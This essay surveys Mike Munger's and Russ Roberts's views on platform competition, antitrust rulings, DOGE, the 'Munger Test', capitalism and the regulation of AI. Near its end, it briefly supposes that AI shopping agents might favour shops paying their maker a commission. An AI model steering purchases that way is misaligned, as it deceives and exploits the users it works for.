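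The more serious loss may be that the prospect of being copied stops Carla from designing the press at all. If the design costs her $60,000, she can recover the money in about 17 months at her original profit of $42,000 a year. If she expects the marketplace to copy the press after a year and bury her listing, she expects to lose $18,000 and does better not to start. This loss won't show up as a higher price, because the press will never exist. Munger's defence of permissionless innovation should make him worry about this. In 2017 he objected to any rule that makes innovators ask their competitors' permission, and Carla is close to needing permission from the marketplace, which can compete with her.

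Roberts's 2014 contrast between Uber, which has rivals, and Nevada's taxi regulator, which has none, is also relevant to Carla's case. A biased ranking is a nuisance if she makes a third of her sales on the marketplace, but if she makes nearly all of them there, the marketplace has power over her much like the regulator's.

### Remedies and court cases

After investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, the Democratic staff of a House subcommittee proposed rules in October 2020 against discrimination by platforms and a presumption that mergers are illegal unless the authorities permit them. They also wanted antitrust law to protect workers, independent businesses and democratic ideals as well as consumers. Tim Wu, a law professor who advised President Biden on competition, discusses another option, structural separation, in the Capitalisn't episode *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?*.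 In Carla's case, separation would let a company run the marketplace or sell garlic presses on it, but not both.

Munger objects most strongly to breaking platforms up. Two half-sized marketplaces would each have fewer sellers and reviews, and he thinks the loss to users would probably exceed the harm the original platform was doing. This is a good argument against splitting one marketplace into two, but a much weaker one against separation, which would leave all the sellers and reviews in one place. With separation, though, buyers would lose the cheaper press.

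A rule against discrimination would let them keep it, but somebody would have to check a secret ranking that changes all the time. Munger's public choice objection applies here. In the podcast about the bakers, he argues that officials who can withhold permission for a merger can engage in rent-seeking themselves by holding up worthwhile deals. Government lawyers also have a reason to bring cases, because litigating raises their future market value. These are sound reasons to keep the rules simple, but a biased ranking can still do harm.

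A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because well-funded AI companies had begun to compete with Google. Another judge ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, and the FTC lost its case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, that November. The FTC's case against Amazon, which includes the charge that Amazon favours its own products in search results, was scheduled for trial in February 2027.

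The Meta ruling depended on how the judge defined Facebook's market, a question Munger also raises. Facebook has few rivals if the market includes only services for keeping up with friends and family. The judge held that it also competes with TikTok and YouTube, and the FTC could not show that it had a monopoly in that larger market.

### The case against "perfect" competition

In his 2025 paper, Munger argues that regulators are wrong to judge markets against the textbook model of perfect competition, in which every firm sells the same product, everyone is fully informed, and no buyer or seller is large enough to affect the price. Real markets never meet all of these conditions, and Munger says that moving closer to one can do harm when another is missing. If buyers can't judge quality for themselves, they rely on brand names, and a brand only reassures them if the firm behind it has a lot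 to lose, so a thousand tiny, anonymous sellers would be the worst arrangement.

One of Munger's examples is JetBlue's attempt to buy Spirit, a struggling low-fare airline, which a judge blocked in January 2024 after the government sued. Munger argued that one medium-sized airline would have competed harder with the industry's leaders than two weak ones, and he expected at least one of them to go bankrupt. Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November, but he has since acknowledged that the causes were more complicated than the failed merger. The bankruptcy also doesn't show that the merger would have been good for passengers, since the judge's concern was that travellers on tight budgets would lose Spirit's low fares.

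He makes a similar argument about news. In 1965 an American network had 22 minutes for its evening broadcast, so it chose its stories carefully, and it checked them because rival networks would seize on any mistake. When publishing costs almost nothing, nobody has to choose and few people check. Munger compares this to the sixteenth century, when cheap, anonymous pamphlets spread rumour and scandal across Europe until publishers built reputations worth protecting. He thinks social media is now close to perfect competition, with countless sources and none that people generally trust. He expects order to return only when a few large organisations stake their reputations on what they publish.

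The comparison doesn't distinguish between the people who post and the companies that carry their posts. Millions of people compete for attention on Facebook, which has only a handful of competitors itself. Facebook was already very large when the trouble Munger describes took hold, and its size didn't lead it to vouch for what its users wrote.

He is also unfair to his opponents when he says they worship perfect competition. In his own summary of Khan's views, he includes her statement that opposing monopoly does not mean "big is bad", and he says she accepts large public utilities under close state control. A judge could rule for Carla without believing that there must be a great many marketplaces.

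Munger does share one of their fears. He thinks the real danger of giant platforms is their political and social power, and he mentions Twitter's ban of Donald Trump while Trump was president. The 2021 book calls for rules that limit this power without restricting the platforms' size. The 2025 paper relies on new competitors entering at scale, which would give users another giant platform to turn to but leave each one free to silence anyone it chose.

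Ratings give platforms power over ordinary users too. Someone whose score falls below a platform's threshold may be shut out, and then has no way to earn a better one. In his 2021 book, Munger considers whether a good record with one service should count with others, so that a careful Airbnb host might find it easier to get a loan. He saw that this could lead companies to record and score almost everything people do, though he thought the state was at least as likely to abuse such scores. People may not resist much. In a survey he cites, British drivers didn't mind letting insurers monitor their driving, and their most common complaint was that the discount, about £28, was too small.

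### Wild problems

Scores and rankings help people choose among things they already want, but Roberts's book *Wild Problems* is about choices that work differently, such as whom to marry or whether to have a child. Munger interviewed him about the new book on 8 August 2022, reversing their usual roles. According to EconTalk's *Russ Roberts and Mike Munger on Wild Problems* (2022), Roberts's starting point was that Google Maps and Waze can find the best route to a destination but can't determine whether someone should go there.

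A navigation app can calculate a route because the driver has already defined success as a short trip to a chosen destination. Large choices have no such fixed measure, because they change the person choosing. In *Grappling With Life's "Wild Problems"*, an episode of The Art of Manliness podcast, Roberts compared such a decision to choosing to become a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what it will be like, it turns the chooser into someone else, and it may be irreversible.

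To use invented numbers, suppose a woman without children rates her present life at 70 out of 100 and expects to rate life as a parent at 50. If she had a child, she would come to rate parenthood at 85 and her old life at 40. Having a child would be a mistake by her present tastes but the right choice by her later ones. An app trained on the records of a million parents might predict all four numbers correctly, but it still couldn't determine which pair she should use. Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how best to satisfy them, but here her preferences are part of what she is choosing.

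Data can still be useful for large decisions. If nearly everyone who enters a certain profession expects to dislike it and does dislike it, both sets of ratings agree and the records are worth reading. Roberts's argument applies when the two sets disagree. An economist might also recommend a trial, such as spending a month in a new city before moving there. Roberts suggests trying things out too, along with paying attention to tradition, but parenthood can't be tried out first.

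Roberts wants people to think about who they hope to become as well as how happy they expect to be. In his review for Econlib, Kling took the practical lesson to be that people facing such choices should step back from their phones and immediate urges and follow their conscience. That advice is more helpful to someone who knows what is right but is tempted to do otherwise than to the woman in the example, who may have a clear conscience either way. Roberts didn't promise a procedure for making such choices, and said in The Second City's *Russ Roberts* (2022) that his book is "not an algorithm for how to live".

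The argument challenges Munger's kind of economics. In 2017 he had called opportunity cost the most important idea in the subject, but a person can't work out the opportunity cost of choosing one life over another if living the other one would change how she values both. Munger's case for permissionless innovation, however, rests on the idea that nobody can judge inventions before people have tried them. Someone who believes that can use ordinary economics to decide whether to rent a drill and still readily believe something similar about marriage or children.

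## Government reform, capitalism and artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Munger and Roberts discussed a plan to have people from the technology industry shrink the federal government. Elon Musk and another entrepreneur, Vivek Ramaswamy, were to run the new Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. In *The Argentinian DOGE*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, one of the hosts thought the name was a play on Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency Musk seems to like.

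### Musk and the bureaucracy

According to the description of EconTalk's *Will DOGE and Musk Make a Difference?* (2025), Munger thought Musk could not use DOGE to reduce the size and power of the bureaucracy, but Roberts was less sure. They discussed the risk of giving some bureaucrats power to rein in others, and less visible political forces that might prevent real change.

Public choice theory offers reasons for Munger's pessimism. Anyone brought in to cut an agency has to rely on its staff to identify wasteful programmes, and the staff have an incentive to name the ones the public would miss most. Americans call this the Washington Monument strategy, because officials short of money may close a famous site first. An outsider who ignores the staff has a great deal of power but knows very little about what he is cutting. There was still reason to be less sure than Munger, because Musk had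 no civil service career to protect, had the president's backing, and had already got rid of most of Twitter's employees without the service collapsing.

Musk had spoken of cutting $2 trillion from a budget of nearly $7 trillion. He left at the end of May 2025, and in November the head of the government's personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. Federal civilian employment fell by about a tenth in roughly a year, a very large cut for peacetime. Yet federal spending rose from about $6.8 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year to about $7 trillion in 2025. Pay and benefits for civilian staff are only about 5% of the budget, so dismissing a tenth of them saves about 0.5% of it, or $35 billion. Most of the budget goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, and DOGE could not change the laws that govern this spending.

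Munger was right about the money but too pessimistic about the number of staff. DOGE's most complete victory was helping to close USAID, the foreign aid agency, most of whose beneficiaries live abroad and can't vote in American elections. Social Security, which pays pensions to tens of millions of American voters, kept its benefits, a contrast that a public choice scholar would have expected.

How harshly to judge a partial success depends on whether one is a directionalist or a destinationist, a distinction Munger drew in another EconTalk episode. Directionalists, like Munger, take politics as it is and try to move outcomes closer to their ideal, while destinationists refuse to compromise on it. When he ran for governor in 2008, he proposed school vouchers for the state's poorest counties, and some fellow free-marketers objected that he should be fighting to eliminate public schools. A directionalist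 could welcome a smaller civil service even while spending rises, provided the cut lasts and the useful work still gets done.

EconTalk returned to the episode in July 2025 with a short essay, "The Enemy of Your Enemy is Not Your Friend", which asked whether delegating the job to big tech had been "hope—or hype". DOGE tried to use software to make up for what its staff didn't know. In June 2025, ProPublica reported on an AI tool built to find unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000, an error that someone who knew the department would have noticed.

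That July Munger was also a guest on IAF's *What Elon Got Wrong About DOGE*, a podcast from a German liberal foundation. In their description, the hosts call DOGE a failed experiment and contrast it with Argentina, where President Javier Milei, who had won election on a promise to cut government spending, cut it by more than a quarter in real terms in 2024. The conversation then moved to what a government should do, a question DOGE had mostly skipped.

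### The Munger Test

Munger took up the related question of who will end up using a power once the government has it in his 52nd appearance, in the second half of 2026. EconTalk introduced the episode with what it calls the Munger Test. Someone who wants to give the government a new power should cross out "government", write in the name of the politician they trust least, and see whether they still like the idea.

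Munger set out the test in a 2014 essay, where he asked readers to replace "the State" with politicians they actually know, in electoral systems with real voters and interest groups. American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy, quotes a blunter version aimed at people who want the state to direct investment. Munger has them replace the state with politicians elected "by voting dominated by large corporate interests", and then with Donald Trump. The think tank's writer scornfully called this Munger's "proudly self-reported pedagogy".

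The test is useful because powers outlast the people who first receive them. But it focuses on the worst case, and a power can be worth having even if a bad president would abuse it. As an invented example, suppose a new power does $10 billion of good in a year under a decent president and $30 billion of harm under a bad one. If one president in five is bad, the power does $2 billion of good in an average year. If more than one in four is bad, it does more harm than good. If the courts can limit the harm to $10 billion, that threshold rises to one in two.

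Someone who takes the test seriously might therefore ask for better safeguards instead of rejecting the power. This approach is close to what Munger admires in James Buchanan, the economist who did most to found public choice. In a 2026 article for Econlib, Munger describes Buchanan's work as a search for rules that let people gain from acting together.

The test also needs a version for markets, because if the government doesn't get a power, someone else may have it, and that person deserves the same suspicion. A reader who replaces "government" with a politician they hate should also replace "the market" with the executive they trust least. The second substitution is most frightening where customers have few other companies to turn to.

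The announced subject of the episode was public choice, which Buchanan called "politics without romance", rather than technology. DOGE would still have made a good example, because anyone who was glad to see Musk given access to federal agencies had to consider who might have the same access under the next president.

### Exchange, markets and capitalism

In EconTalk's *What Is Capitalism?*, released on 7 July 2025, Munger described three stages of economic development: voluntary exchange, markets and capitalism.

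Voluntary exchange needs only two people who value things differently, so that a trade leaves both better off. Markets are institutions that make such trades easy between strangers, and they depend on justice, meaning respect for other people's persons, property and promises. A larger market also allows more division of labour. Munger had given an example in *Permissionless Innovation*, on The Answer Is Transaction Costs, in which four factory workers each make a quarter of a shoe, and the shoe costs a tenth as much as an artisan's. The saving requires enough buyers to keep all four workers busy.

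Capitalism adds liquidity, which is money not yet turned into a particular building or machine. Liquidity lets people start building now in expectation of profits that will arrive years later, if at all. Munger calls this "time travel".

The episode also compared debt with equity, a share in the ownership of a company. Suppose an inventor needs $1 million, and her company has a one in ten chance of being worth $30 million and is otherwise worth nothing. A bank that lends her the money at 10% gets back $1.1 million one time in ten, or $110,000 on average, so it will refuse. An investor who buys half the company for $1 million gets $15 million one time in ten, or $1.5 million on average. The investor will probably lose everything on this company, but someone who backs 20 unrelated companies like it has only about a 12% chance that all of them fail. A borrower also has to make repayments on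 schedule, which leaves less money for expansion.

Uber is a good example of time travel. It had its first full year of operating profit in 2023, 14 years after its founding, and until then its investors covered the losses. Their money also complicates Munger's account of the company, because early rides were cheap partly due to this subsidy, which had nothing to do with transaction costs. Fares rose when investors wanted a return.

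Munger and Roberts ended the July conversation by discussing human needs beyond material well-being. They returned to the subject with an example on 16 March 2026, in EconTalk's 20th-anniversary episode, which was Munger's 51st appearance. Duke University gives its students free tickets to its basketball game against the University of North Carolina, although it could sell them for millions of dollars. To get one, students camp in tents for weeks and take a 58-question trivia exam. Border guards sound air horns at three in the morning. Students have also written a 50-page constitution that provides for an appeals court.

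Munger and Roberts discussed an explanation for Duke's ticket queue based on community and belonging, and on the psychology that bonds fighter pilots. An app could hand out the tickets in ten seconds, but it would ruin the sense of community that students queue for. The queue looks terrible by the reasoning Munger had used to defend surge pricing, since it takes weeks of students' time and the university collects nothing. His theory usually treats the trouble of arranging an exchange as a loss, but at Duke much of that trouble helps create the community.

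Munger has also become more attentive to the people who lose when an economy changes, whom he called "collateral damage" in 2014. In *Interview with Mike Munger*, recorded in 2026 for Britain's Society of Professional Economists, he argued that economists have focused too much on total gains and too little on losers. He said that trade and the division of labour can make everyone better off but don't guarantee it. He thinks people should read Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* together with *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, because commerce relies on sympathy and on caring what others think.

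### Munger on regulating AI

EconTalk doesn't present AI as the subject of any of these episodes, or of Munger's appearance on 30 September 2024, which was about Bruno Leoni, an Italian legal philosopher who influenced Friedrich Hayek's ideas about law. The best-documented remark about AI from Munger's appearances is still from January 2017, when he worried that it might make jobs scarce. There is no comparable record of him and Roberts debating whether to regulate AI.

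Munger took up that question on his own podcast with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He introduced the conversation as partly about how hard it is to know what comes next in AI and the transaction costs of regulating it. A book by Thierer had influenced Munger while he was writing *Tomorrow 3.0*.

Thierer has written against licensing AI and against creating what he calls an "FDA for algorithms", after the US agency that approves drugs. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which, as he puts it, an innovation is guilty until proven innocent. Like Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* he says changed his life, he thinks this approach is itself unsafe. He said on The Answer Is Transaction Costs that the internet is the best recent test of his view. Telephones had barely changed for decades, but in the early 1990s Americans became more relaxed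 about risk in information technology, policy followed, and change became very fast.

Munger added that such rules can attract two kinds of supporters, whom public choice scholars call Baptists and bootleggers. The term comes from two groups that both liked laws against selling alcohol. The Baptists had moral objections, and the bootleggers wanted to sell it illegally. Something similar could happen with AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the United States should consider licensing powerful models. If a licence cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay for it, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank could not. The big company would benefit from the rule even if its fears about AI were sincere, and those fears might also be justified.

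Munger's favourite example of permissionless innovation is a souk in Mesopotamia about 4,000 years ago. Anyone could rent a stall for a fixed fee and try to sell whatever they liked, and they soon learned what people would buy. He allowed that the souk may have banned the sale of human body parts. This concession matters for AI because hardly anyone opposes all limits on what can be sold. People disagree about which AI systems should be sold as freely as bags of wheat and which should be checked first.

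The show notes have Wildavsky saying "Go!" and Munger's son Kevin saying "Not so fast, there Scooter!" Kevin Munger, a political scientist who studies social media, has argued that life online changes so quickly that an experiment's findings may no longer hold by the time anyone can use them. This is a good reason for caution, because trial and error teaches people something only if the next trial resembles the last one. Driverless cars meet that condition, because next year's roads will be much the same. But if a company replaces its AI model every few months, a school that has just worked out how its pupils misuse the old model may have to start again.

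Munger's views leave more room for AI rules than the word "permissionless" suggests. He told Thierer that innovation needs rules that are known and relatively fixed, and credited the legal scholar Richard Epstein with the argument. In the SPE interview he distinguished the burden of existing rules from uncertainty about future ones, and said that both can discourage long-term investment. A government that leaves AI alone avoids the burden but not necessarily the uncertainty, because companies may fear that the first serious accident will bring a hasty ban. A clear and modest rule could discourage investment less than years of uncertainty would.

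### Roberts and his guests on AI

Roberts has discussed AI on EconTalk far more often, with guests who disagree sharply. In August 2023 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told him that AI was likely to end very badly for humanity unless people took serious action. Mowshowitz complained that the debate was shallow because people assumed they had to be for or against technological progress in general. His point is a problem for Thierer, because someone can think most industries need far more freedom to experiment and still want to stop AI.

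The economist Tyler Cowen had taken the other side a few months earlier, in May 2023, when he told Roberts that people who feared extinction needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to give power to the state. Cowen returned on 30 March 2026 to talk about work and education. According to EconTalk, he wasn't worried about what AI would do to the workplace, and he argued that college classes should spend significant time on learning to use AI.

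In a February 2025 episode with the economist Peter Boettke, Roberts also asked whether AI might make a planned economy work better. Hayek had argued that planners can never gather the knowledge that millions of people hold about their own work and wants. AI can gather more of it than a ministry could. But some of that knowledge doesn't exist until people make a choice or try something new, which is also the basis of Munger's case for experiment.

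These guests' opinions are not Roberts's own. He has interviewed at length both people who fear AI and people who welcome it, including the investor Reid Hoffman, in a January 2025 episode called "Why AI Is Good for Humans". Roberts's own most developed argument, in *Wild Problems*, is that an algorithm can't settle choices that change the person making them. The same concern came up in his 2026 conversation with Cowen, when they discussed whether college is valuable for helping students become the people they want to be, apart from any subject they master. If a student asks AI to write an essay, the essay may be better, but the student hasn't done the thinking. Cowen's advice to teach students to use AI well is sensible preparation for a job, but it less obviously answers Roberts's question, since a student can become very skilled with AI and still avoid the hard parts of an education.

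In April 2026 Roberts and the policy writer Dean Ball discussed a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. The department wanted Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful use", including classified military work. Anthropic wanted limits in its contract, and the argument touched on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance at home. A reader applying the Munger Test would imagine the politician they trust least controlling an AI system that can watch the whole population, and would probably side with Anthropic. The companion test gives a less comfortable answer, because siding with Anthropic leaves a private executive deciding what the armed forces may do. The government can look for another supplier, though only a few companies make AI models this capable, while a citizen under surveillance has no alternative.

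### An inference about AI agents

Munger's three transaction costs also suggest what may happen now that AI agents have begun to shop for their users, though this is an inference from his framework and not a report of his views. Triangulation should become much easier, since an agent can compare a hundred sellers and use an unfamiliar website as readily as a familiar one. The marketplace that drove out Carla's garlic press could charge $2 more than its rival only because shoppers disliked switching, and an agent would remove most of that advantage. Transfer should become easier too, at least the forms, payments and returns, though someone would still have to move the goods. This would help renting more than buying. If an agent saves six minutes per transaction for someone who values an hour at $20, it saves time worth $2 on buying a drill and $20 on renting one ten times. Trust is harder,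 because the user now has to trust the agent as well as the seller, and the agent may favour shops that pay its maker a commission, or be misled by fake reviews. Munger has observed that platforms spread economic activity among many people while growing enormous themselves. The company that supplies the agent would know what millions of people want to buy, and it could become a more powerful middleman than the marketplaces its agent searches.
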